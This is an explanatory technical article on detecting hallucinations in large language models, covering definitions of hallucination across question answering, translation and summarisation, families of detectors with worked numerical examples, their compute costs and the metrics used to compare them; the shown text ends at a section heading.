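# Hallucination detection in large language models: benchmarks for question answering, translation and summarisation, and how detectors are compared

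## What counts as a hallucination, and what does it mean to detect one?

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to other text, such as an answer to a question, a translation of a sentence or a summary of a news article. "Hallucination" usually means output that reads well but is false or has no basis in the material the user supplied. A hallucination detector looks for such output automatically by giving each output a score, and a good detector scores hallucinations higher than sound output. Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions, sentences or articles with a rule for deciding which outputs are wrong.

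In everyday use, a hallucination is roughly "a plausible but false or misleading response", the definition that *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) takes from the Merriam-Webster dictionary. The same paper mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained nonexistent cases. Researchers have used the word for longer and less consistently. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to details that the article does not support, and it later came to cover false statements about the world in general.

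The older meanings are still in use, and the same output can be a hallucination under one but not another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on trivia questions might not, because it is true.

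### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality means that an output agrees with the facts about the world, while faithfulness means that it is supported by the text supplied to the model, such as an article or a source sentence. Belikova and Rykov (2026) point out in *Mycelium*, a study of how detection benchmarks differ, that an output can have either property without the other.

A news article used in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between being faithful to a source and being factual. The article reports that the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London with 70% of the votes cast. One model's summary placed the election in 2016. That is true, but the year appears nowhere in the article, so the detail is factual but unfaithful. If the newspaper had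 misprinted the vote share as 17%, a summary that repeated that figure would be faithful but false.

Maynez and colleagues say a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it is unsupported by the article, even if that part is true. But they also argued that summarisers should be free to add correct background knowledge when it improves the summary, and noted that the field had no consensus on this. The disagreement mattered little for the systems they studied, because over 90% of the added details were wrong. It probably matters more for models with better background knowledge. Even in 2020, the models with large-scale pretraining had the highest share of true additions.

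Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by requiring every benchmark to specify its "reference world", meaning the source of truth for the task, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. This does not fully cover the older definitions, and benchmark designers still have to decide how to label claims that the source doesn't mention. If the article doesn't give the year and "2016" is therefore labelled unknown, the summary with that date passes under Liu and colleagues' rule but fails under the rule of Maynez and colleagues.

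### Hallucinations and other errors

Every hallucination is a fault of some kind, but whether every fault is a hallucination depends on the task.

In question answering, a hallucination is nearly the same thing as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which excludes errors such as spelling mistakes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a smaller class, confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on the next. If a model repeats a popular misconception on every run, its answer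 is false but is not a confabulation.

When Farquhar and colleagues tested their detector on question answering, they counted every incorrect answer as a case to detect, including misconceptions. Most work on question answering does the same because there is no easy way to tell the kinds of wrong answer apart. A few benchmarks try to distinguish them. In *HalluScore* (2026), human annotators counted only unsupported claims about the world and misreadings of the question as hallucinations, and did not count cautious answers.

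Translation researchers distinguish hallucinations from other errors much more sharply. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) count a translation as a hallucination only if it is detached from the source. In one of their examples, a system translated a German sentence about moving into hotel rooms, opening the windows and admiring the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." They class a mistranslated name or a missing clause as an ordinary error, even though it can do a reader more harm, because the system was still translating the source sentence. Professional translators labelled 3,415 suspicious-looking translations for them and found 2,048 correct, 1,073 with ordinary errors and 294 hallucinations. Counting every error as a hallucination, as trivia benchmarks do, would have more than quadrupled the number of hallucinations.

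Those translations came from a system built only to translate. General-purpose language models fail differently, and what counts as a hallucination has changed as a result. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe additions of a word or two that fit the context perfectly. One Dutch translation named North Korea where the English source had "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". A human translator might have added the name to help the reader, though in some settings doing so would be politically delicate. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) goes further and counts a refusal to translate, or output in the wrong language, as a hallucination.

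In summarisation, hallucination is judged separately from the quality of the summary. Maynez and colleagues told their annotators to ignore quality and mark only words the article did not support. A summary that leaves out the article's main point is a bad one, but the omission is not a hallucination. The unsupported words were of two types. Some misrepresented material from the article, as when a summary called Sadiq Khan, then a candidate, the "former London mayor". These are usually called intrinsic hallucinations. Others, called extrinsic hallucinations, added information that was not in the article, such as "2016".

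### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Many detectors rely on how a language model produces text. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the prompt and the text so far. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the output is complete.

The probability of a whole output is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, write it as

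$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the output, $L$ its length in tokens and $y_{<j}$ the tokens before position $j$. Suppose a model writes "Portugal" as two tokens and gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.99. The answer then has probability 0.891, and its sequence log-probability is about −0.12. A figure near zero means that the model put most of its probability on these exact tokens. It does not mean that the answer is true. Nor does a low figure mean that it is false, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability of one correct answer among them.

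The program commonly picks the next token either by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, or by sampling, which draws at random according to the probabilities. With sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Such variation can help a detector because it is visible without knowing the right date. This method doesn't detect a misconception that the model repeats identically every time.

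### The five steps of a test

Every test of a detector follows the same sequence, and one question from Farquhar and colleagues is enough to show it: "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" (BSkyB was a British satellite broadcaster.)

1. The researcher gives the model a prompt. Here it is the bare question, so the model has to answer from what it learned in training. With an encyclopaedia passage attached, the same question would test reading instead. The choice of dataset enters at this step, and so does much of the trouble in comparing tasks, because a trivia question, a German sentence and a news article call for different things from the model.

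2. The model generates an output. Llama 2 Chat, in its 70-billion-parameter version, answered "1 October 1998." In this test the evaluated model wrote the answer itself, an arrangement known as live generation. Other benchmarks supply stored text from older models, or text in which somebody planted the errors on purpose, and planted errors can leave clues that have nothing to do with truth. Length matters as well. A date is either right or wrong, whereas a paragraph can be both, and then someone must decide whether to score the whole or its parts.

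3. Someone, or some program, labels the output as correct or wrong. The reference answer states that the service was launched in 1998. A human reader would accept the model's more precise date, but a program that demands matching words might not. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, warn that a failed exact match does not by itself establish a hallucination, since the list of accepted answers may simply lack a valid one. Any mistake here passes silently into the final result, where it looks like a mistake by the detector.

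4. The detector assigns its score. It works without the reference answer, because nobody would need a detector if the right answer were at hand. Farquhar and colleagues sampled further answers from the model and measured how far their meanings diverged. Some gave the full date and others only the year. Their method treated these as different meanings, so a correct answer received a high score. Detectors also differ in what they need at this step: some work from text alone, while others require token probabilities or the model's internal states.

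5. The researcher repeats all this for hundreds or thousands of questions and condenses the scores and labels into a summary statistic. The commonest is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so that 0.5 is what guessing would give. The BSkyB answer, correct but with a high score, pulls this number down. Different statistics penalise such a case differently, and an average over several datasets can hide it.

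Belikova and Rykov conclude that the final score always reflects both the detector and the benchmark. The BSkyB question supports this on a small scale. If the resampled answers had all happened to include the day, or if the method had grouped dates more loosely, the same detector would have looked better on the same model.

### What a score is for

The plainest use of a score is to withhold an answer. Terven and colleagues set this up as a small betting problem. With a confidence threshold $\tau$, a correct answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one costs $\tau$, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, showing it earns on average

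$$p(1-\tau) - (1-p)\tau = p - \tau,$$

so the system should answer only when $p$ exceeds $\tau$. At a threshold of 0.85, one mistake wipes out the gain from more than five correct answers.

They then trained a separate component to estimate $p$ for answers from the model Qwen3-14B. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, it let through 30.9% of the answers, against 20.2% for a filter based on the model's own estimate of whether it was right. The share of wrong answers among those released fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The component also beat the filter on NQ-Open, a question set it was not trained on, but there the system would have scored higher by never answering.

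There are alternatives to withholding an answer. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital sending doubtful diagnoses to a specialist. Farquhar and colleagues suggest warning the user, or running a search before answering. An editor with ten thousand machine translations and time to check a hundred would want them ranked from most to least suspicious, and only the order would matter. The betting rule requires a score that also works as a probability. A detector can rank outputs well even if its scores are meaningless as probabilities.

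### How often a model hallucinates, and how well a detector finds it

The term "hallucination benchmark" covers two different measurements, which *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) lists separately. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's outputs that are hallucinations, so it describes the model. Detector performance is how well a detector's scores separate hallucinated outputs from the others. If a model answered every question wrongly, its hallucination rate would be the worst possible, but the detector's AUROC would be undefined because there would be no correct answers to compare with the wrong ones.

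A model's accuracy and a detector's score on that model are only loosely connected. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered only 6.0% of 200 TriviaQA questions correctly, yet a crude detector based on word overlap between sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.836 on it. That AUROC is a rough estimate because only 12 answers were correct, but it shows that a detector can score well even when the model is usually wrong.

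*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) measures how often models hallucinate separately from how well detectors catch it. It runs nine detectors on the same labelled set of model answers to questions about medical images, so each model has one hallucination rate regardless of the detector. Across five models, the rates ranged from 44.1% to 76.5%. The detector RadFlag did best on the model with the middle rate, scoring 54.7 on a scale where 50 is chance. It scored below chance on the other four, including the model that hallucinated least.

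A model's accuracy and a detector's performance can change by different amounts. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) compares these changes by dividing the drop in a model's accuracy between English and another language by the change in the detector's AUROC, then taking the base-10 logarithm of the ratio's absolute value. A value of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC. The two can also move in opposite directions. If a better model stops making the errors on which its sampled answers disagree, most of its remaining errors will be consistent across samples, and a detector that looks for disagreement could score worse even though the model hallucinates less.

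## How do detectors turn a model's behaviour into a score?

Almost all detectors measure something that tends to correlate with correctness, rather than correctness itself. Some measure how probable the wording was, or how much several answers to the same question disagree. Others use the model's assessment of its own answer or the numbers it computed internally, and a few compare the output with a source text. These measures fail to match correctness in different ways.

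The choice among them depends first on access to the model. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets. Black-box detectors use only text, so they work even on a model that a company offers through a website. Grey-box detectors also use token probabilities. White-box detectors need the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token) or other internal signals, so they usually require a copy of the model.

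Papers define these labels differently. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, call a detector white-box if it needs anything beyond text, so a method that uses only token probabilities is white-box in their benchmark but grey-box in OpenHalDet. Access to a model can also change. GPT-4's token probabilities were not available when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but they were by the time the paper appeared.

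### The probability of the output

The simplest grey-box score is one minus the probability of the whole output, $1 - P(y \mid x)$. It needs almost no extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities when it generates the output. Its main weakness is that it depends on length. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 3-token answer has probability $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ and a 30-token answer has probability $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. The longer answer therefore scores 0.96 and the shorter one 0.27, even though the token probabilities are the same in both.

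Length normalisation removes this effect by averaging the log-probabilities instead of adding them. Perplexity is the usual form:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)\right).$$

Both answers in the example have a perplexity of $1/0.9$, or about 1.11.

Whether to normalise for length depends on the task. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that normalising assumes long outputs are no more uncertain than short ones. This is sometimes roughly true, but the reference answers in the trivia dataset TriviaQA are short, so a long answer may well be a sign of error, and the raw probability reflects that. Farquhar and colleagues normalise anyway, while acknowledging that the practice has some empirical success but little theoretical justification.

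Averaging can also hide a single improbable token. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.1 to the year in a 30-token sentence and 0.99 to every other token. The perplexity is 1.09, which is lower than that of the sentence with 0.9 throughout, even though the year is the kind of detail that is likely to be wrong.

Token entropy uses the whole distribution at each position, not just the probability of the chosen token:

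$$H_j = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid y_{<j}, x)\log P(v \mid y_{<j}, x),$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Two tokens with the same probability can have very different entropies. If the chosen token has probability 0.5 and a single rival has the other 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty rivals share the other half equally, it is 2.65. A detector can take the mean of these values over the output, or the maximum, which is more sensitive to one doubtful year.

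All of these scores measure how sure the model was of its wording, so they penalise hesitation between phrasings and can miss a popular misconception. Claim-conditioned probability, one of the methods that Vashurin and colleagues implement, tries to remove the doubt about wording. It swaps each token for the model's main alternatives and uses an entailment model to decide whether the altered text still supports the original or contradicts it. The score for the token is

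$$\frac{\text{probability of the alternatives that support the original}}{\text{probability of those that support or contradict it}}.$$

Suppose that after "The service was launched in" the model gives "1998" a probability of 0.4, "October" 0.4 and "1999" 0.1. The month neither supports nor contradicts the year, so the detector ignores it and scores "1998" at $0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8$, compared with a plain token probability of 0.4.

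Another variant, pointwise mutual information, asks how much the prompt contributed. It averages the following quantity over the tokens:

$$\log\frac{P(y_j \mid y_{<j})}{P(y_j \mid y_{<j}, x)}.$$

A high value means that the output would have been about as likely, or more likely, without the prompt. In principle, the score is well suited to detecting detached translations, since "The staff were very friendly and helpful" is a plausible sentence whatever the German source was about. Computing the score requires a second pass through the model without the prompt. The score doesn't test truth, because a correct answer can also be easy to guess from its first words.

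### Disagreement among samples

A detector can also give the model the same prompt several times and compare the answers. They should mostly agree if the model has learned the fact and vary if it is guessing. This method needs only the generated text, but each extra sample takes about as much computation as the original answer.

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) describes a common procedure. The detector samples $m$ answers, computes a similarity for every pair, and combines the similarities into a score. Most methods of this kind differ only in the last two steps.

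#### Comparing words

Lexical similarity compares the answers word by word and averages the overlap over all pairs. Vashurin and colleagues trace it to research on machine translation. One measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of words that two answers share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. It takes little compute, but Lin and colleagues note that it ignores word order and cannot capture negation. A detector using it would find more agreement between "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe", which share four of five words and score 0.8, than between "Paris" and "It's Paris", which mean the same thing but score 0.5.

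#### Comparing meanings

An entailment model can compare meanings instead. It reads two texts and gives probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) includes a version that treats each sample as evidence for or against the main answer. In Li and colleagues' implementation, the detector splits the main answer into sentences, averages the probability of contradiction over the $K$ samples, and takes the worst sentence:

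$$s = \max_j \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P(\text{contradiction} \mid \text{sample}_k, \text{sentence}_j).$$

This method never compares the samples with each other, so *LUQ* (2024), which introduced a related score for long texts, classes it as a measure of confidence in one answer.

Similarity-graph methods compare all the samples with one another. They treat each answer as a point and connect every pair by a line whose weight is their similarity. Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers when asked which European country has fado as its national music. Seven mean Portugal, two mean Spain and one means Italy. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 for two answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. The simplest score is the number of distinct meanings, which is 3 here.

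Real similarities are less clear-cut. Lin and colleagues use the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god, where "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor wholly different ones. They therefore propose a continuous version of the count. With $W$ the matrix of similarities and $D$ the diagonal matrix that holds the sum of each row, they compute

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2}, \qquad U = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\max(0, 1-\lambda_k),$$

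where $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $L$, numbers that reflect how the graph divides into clusters. With similarities of only 0 and 1, this gives exactly the number of separate groups, so the fado example again scores 3.

Counting meanings ignores how common each one is. A split of 4, 3 and 3 would also score 3, although the model would then be much less settled on an answer. The degree matrix score reflects the difference. It is one minus the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer's similarity to itself:

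$$U_{\text{deg}} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{trace}(D)}{m^2}.$$

In the fado example, the row sums add up to $7 \times 7 + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 54$, so the score is $1 - 54/100 = 0.46$. For the more even split it is 0.66.

Other methods use the same graph in more elaborate ways. Eccentricity turns eigenvectors of $L$ into coordinates for the answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes it as measuring the spread of these coordinates around a central point. Kernel language entropy uses a model of heat spreading through the graph. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) explains that the entropy is high when the graph has many disconnected clusters and low when it is fully connected.

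#### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy also groups the answers by meaning, but then measures the uncertainty of the resulting distribution. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further. If $p_c$ is the probability of meaning $c$, then

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

The version that needs only text estimates $p_c$ by the share of samples with that meaning. For the fado example it gives

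$$-(0.7\log 0.7 + 0.2\log 0.2 + 0.1\log 0.1) = 0.80 \text{ nats},$$

where nats are the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. If the detector counted the ten wordings separately, each would have a share of 0.1 and the entropy would be $\log 10 = 2.30$, the highest possible with ten samples. All but 0.80 of that reflects only the choice of words.

The standard version of semantic entropy is grey-box and adds up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each group that shares a meaning. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate it with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 0.94, and merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues found that the text-only version performed about as well as the standard one.

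The score depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris" alone is not a statement and so entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." To check the entailment model, Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 outputs by hand and found it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions. Ten samples form 45 pairs, but the method can need fewer comparisons because it checks each new answer against only one member of each existing group.

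Papers also compute semantic entropy in different ways. The formula Kuhn and colleagues printed averages $-\log p_c$ over the groups with equal weight, which gives 1.42 for the fado example. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, which gives the 0.80 above. The two formulas can rank questions differently, so papers that report results for "semantic entropy" may have tested different detectors. Farquhar and colleagues also used ten samples, while Li and colleagues used five, which limits the entropy to $\log 5 = 1.61$.

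#### A score for the question or for the answer

Semantic entropy gives the fado question a score of 0.80 whether the user sees "Portugal" or "Italy". Lin and colleagues call this kind of score uncertainty, a property of the question, and distinguish it from confidence in a particular answer. Their graph also gives confidence, which is the answer's row sum in the similarity matrix divided by the number of samples. "Portugal" agrees with seven of the ten samples, counting itself, and "Italy" with only one, so their confidence scores are 0.7 and 0.1. They found that confidence more reliably predicts whether a given answer is correct.

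The difference matters less if the system always shows its most probable answer. Farquhar and colleagues judged correctness on a separate answer sampled at a low temperature, and calculated the entropy from ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a low value makes the most probable tokens even more likely. Kuhn and colleagues reported that the choice of temperature can affect performance significantly, whereas Farquhar and colleagues did not find their version particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

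Some methods combine agreement with probability. SAR (shifting attention to relevance) raises the probability of a sample when other probable samples resemble it. This works like semantic entropy, but without hard boundaries between groups. A newer score from Kang and colleagues combines the answer's probability with its average similarity to the samples.

#### When agreement is misleading

Sampling measures how stable an answer is, so a mistake that the model repeats in every sample gets a semantic entropy of zero. *SAC3* (2023) tries to expose such mistakes by rephrasing the question and asking a second model. In one of its examples, the second model correctly replied that the only factors of 3691 are 1 and itself, which conflicted with the first model's answer. The approach helps only if the second model does not share the first one's error.

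Answers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl, as of 2023. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season. The problem is bigger for summaries, because two faithful summaries may select different facts from the article. Neither then entails the other, so a detector that groups by meaning counts them as disagreeing.

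### Asking the model

A detector can simply ask the model whether its answer is right. In the method known as P(True), the model receives the question and a proposed answer, followed by a request to judge it true or false. The detector then reads the probability of the token for "true" and returns

$$s = 1 - P(\text{"True"} \mid x, y).$$

This grey-box method takes one extra query. If token probabilities are unavailable, the detector can repeat the query and count how often the model replies "true".

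Papers differ considerably in how they ask a model to judge an answer. Farquhar and colleagues first sampled several answers and showed the model the whole list before asking about the main one. They also put up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, each with the correct verdict, so their version uses some labelled data as well as extra sampling. Li and colleagues gave the model only the task and the answer, and told it to act as a strict teacher who ends with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

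A detector that uses stated confidence needs only the model's text. The model gives a number, such as 0.8, and the detector subtracts it from one to get the score. Some versions ask for the number together with the answer, and others ask in a second message. The model can also list several guesses with a confidence for each, or choose from phrases that the researcher has matched to numbers. The program that reads the reply can also affect the result. Li and colleagues' program accepts decimals, percentages and ratings out of 10 or 100, and assigns 0.5 if it can't find a number.

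These methods measure the model's own assessment of its answer, which may rest on the same false information as the answer. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) show a model that gave a wrong figure for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica and then said it was "100% confident". They also asked GPT-4o mini for the best cookbook by Jamie Feldman, who is probably fictional, and it named a book that does not seem to exist. When asked about its confidence, it apologised and named a real book by someone else.

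Self-assessment also requires a sufficiently capable model. Vashurin and colleagues cite earlier work in which P(True) beat sequence probability for models with at least 70 billion parameters. In their own question-answering tests with the much smaller Mistral 7B, P(True) was on average no better than ordering the answers at random.

### Internal states

White-box detectors look for signs of error in the hidden states. Most of them use a probe, a small classifier that learns from examples. The researcher collects answers from the model, labels each as right or wrong, and saves the hidden states. The probe then learns to predict the label, and for a new answer it returns

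$$s = P_{\text{probe}}(\text{wrong} \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the vector of hidden-state values. SAPLMA is a well-known example. Li and colleagues' version averages the hidden states over the tokens of the answer and feeds the result to a small neural network. Once the network is trained, a score takes less than a millisecond and no extra text from the model.

The main advantage of a probe over sampling is that it can in principle catch errors the model makes every time, because its labels come from outside the model. But it learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training set, which may have little to do with truth. If the model did badly on questions about sport, the probe could learn to recognise questions about sport. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe on the last hidden state and found that its performance fell when the test questions came from a different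 dataset.

Semantic entropy probes can be trained without labels for whether answers are correct. Researchers sample answers to a set of training questions, compute the semantic entropy of each question, and train the probe to predict it from the hidden states of a single answer. Sampling is necessary only during training. At best, the probe reproduces semantic entropy, so it also has trouble detecting mistakes that the model makes consistently. Li and colleagues include a detector called a semantic entropy probe in OpenHalDet, but according to their implementation notes, they trained it on labels for correct and hallucinated answers. Its OpenHalDet scores are therefore those of an ordinary supervised probe, which needs labels but is not limited to what semantic entropy can detect.

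EigenScore requires no training at all. It samples several answers, represents each by a vector of hidden-state values, and measures how widely the vectors spread. Li and colleagues compute

$$s = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\log_{10}\sigma_i,$$

where $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$ are the singular values of the vectors' covariance matrix, after the addition of 0.001 along its diagonal. Each singular value describes the spread in one direction. If all the samples are identical there is no spread, every $\sigma_i$ equals 0.001, and the score has its lowest value, −3. EigenScore is close to semantic entropy in what it measures, with distance between hidden states in place of an entailment model. It therefore needs white-box access and still pays for the samples.

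Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels. It uses pairs of hidden states, one for a positive and one for a negative version of the same claim. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimises the average of

$$\min(p_0, p_1)^2 + \big(p_0 - (1 - p_1)\big)^2.$$

The first term pushes the probe towards confident outputs, and the second pushes its two outputs to add up to one, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so a probe that scored true statements as false and false statements as true would satisfy it equally well. Li and colleagues used labelled examples to decide whether a high score meant true or false.

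Density-based methods use hidden states to measure how unfamiliar a case is. They summarise the hidden states of the training data by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and score a new case by its Mahalanobis distance,

$$(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

Vashurin and colleagues note that such methods are good at spotting inputs unlike the training data and take little compute, but need access to that data. How unusual a question is does not determine whether the model answers it correctly.

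### External checkers

In translation and summarisation, a separate program can compare the output with the source text. This method needs only the two texts, so it works for any model, or even for a human writer. The amount of computation depends on the checking program, which has to process the source as well as the output.

An entailment model can treat a news article as the premise and each sentence of the summary as a claim. The score is either the probability that the article contradicts the sentence or one minus the probability that it supports it. If a summary adds "2016" and the article gives no year, the article neither supports nor contradicts the addition, so only a score based on support would reliably flag it. Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research that found that entailment correlated with faithfulness. The entailment and yes-or-no versions of *SelfCheckGPT* grew out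 of such checks, but they use the model's own samples in place of the article.

A translation quality estimator predicts the rating that a human would give a translation, working from the source sentence and the translation without a reference translation. Developers train it on translations that people have rated. Because it measures overall quality, not just hallucination, a clumsy but complete translation may get a lower rating than a fluent one with a single invented detail.

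An LLM judge receives the source, the output and an instruction, for example to check whether the source supports every statement in the output. The detector uses the judge's verdict, or the probability of that verdict, as the score. This resembles P(True), but the judge is usually a different model from the one that produced the output. Li and colleagues also use a language model, GPT-4o mini, to label outputs as correct or incorrect. It receives the reference answers, so it is their labelling rule and not a detector.

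When external checkers work, they measure faithfulness to a source text rather than factuality. They are harder to use on trivia questions, which come without a source text. An LLM judge can then use only what it learned in training, unless the system looks up evidence. Vashurin and colleagues object that fact-checkers usually depend on outside knowledge sources, which are generally incomplete.

### What the scores cost

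Li and colleagues timed their detectors on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets, using the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a single graphics processor. The times are averages over the datasets and include collecting the samples or hidden states.

| Detector | Access | Extra tokens generated per example | Seconds per 100 examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | Grey-box | 0 | 4.5 |
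| SAPLMA | White-box | 0 | 4.6 |
| Stated confidence | Black-box | 3.2 | 10.9 |
| Self-evaluation, a form of P(True) | Grey-box | 68.3 | 173.9 |
| EigenScore | White-box | 224.3 | 433.7 |
| Lexical similarity | Black-box | 224.3 | 435.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | Black-box | 224.3 | 441.1 |
| Semantic entropy | Grey-box | 224.3 | 443.8 |

Sampling methods spend nearly all their time generating the five extra samples. Semantic entropy took only 8.5 seconds longer than simple word overlap, so a cruder comparison saves very little time. Self-evaluation was slow for a single query because the model could write a long reply before its verdict. SAPLMA's time excludes labelling its training answers, which can take considerable time when people do it.

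## How is a detector's performance measured?

Most statistics for detectors measure order, meaning whether wrong outputs get higher scores than correct ones. Others measure what happens at a single cut-off, or whether a score works as a probability. The same detector can look good on one and poor on another. Suppose a model answers four questions and a detector gives each answer an uncertainty score:

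| Answer | Uncertainty | Label |
|---|---:|---|
| A | 0.1 | right |
| B | 0.3 | wrong |
| C | 0.6 | right |
| D | 0.9 | wrong |

The detector correctly puts A at the bottom and D at the top, but it has B and C the wrong way round.

### AUROC

A user who wants warnings has to choose a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. As the threshold falls, both rise from 0 to 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and AUROC is the area under it.

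Counting pairs gives the same number. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), a study of uncertainty in systems made of several language models, writes it in the form

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|W|\,|C|}\sum_{v \in W}\sum_{w \in C}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_v > s_w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}(s_v = s_w)\right],$$

where $W$ is the set of wrong outputs, $C$ the set of correct ones and $s$ the detector's score. The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as half. The example has four pairs of a wrong and a right answer. D scores above both A and C, while B scores above A but below C. The detector orders three of the four pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 0.75.

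AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare detectors that use a log-probability, an entropy or a distance. It needs enough correct and incorrect outputs to be reliable. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered only 5 of 200 trivia questions correctly, so moving one correct answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top would have changed the AUROC by 0.2. The study's 95% confidence intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. Semantic entropy ranked first of four detectors on this model, with an AUROC of 0.892, and last on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with 0.691, but the intervals overlap too much for either ranking to be strong evidence of which detector is better.

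### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, summarises precision over all levels of recall. In the example, a high threshold flags only D, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. To catch B, the detector must also flag C, and precision falls to 2/3. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision each time the detector finds a wrong answer, which gives $(1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$.

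Chance level is 0.5 for AUROC but not for AUPRC. As *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* points out, a detector that gives every output the same score has an AUPRC equal to the share of wrong outputs. In the example, that share happens to be 0.5.

AUROC and AUPRC can differ greatly when errors are rare. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) tests detectors that look for the first token of each hallucinated phrase. One of them reached an AUROC of 0.895 but an AUPRC of only 0.362, where random scores would have given 0.024. The detector may still be useful, but AUROC alone makes the task look nearly solved. If 24 tokens in 1,000 begin a hallucination, a detector that catches 80% of them with a false-positive rate of 10% would find about 19 and raise about 98 false alarms, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

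### Rejection curves and PRR

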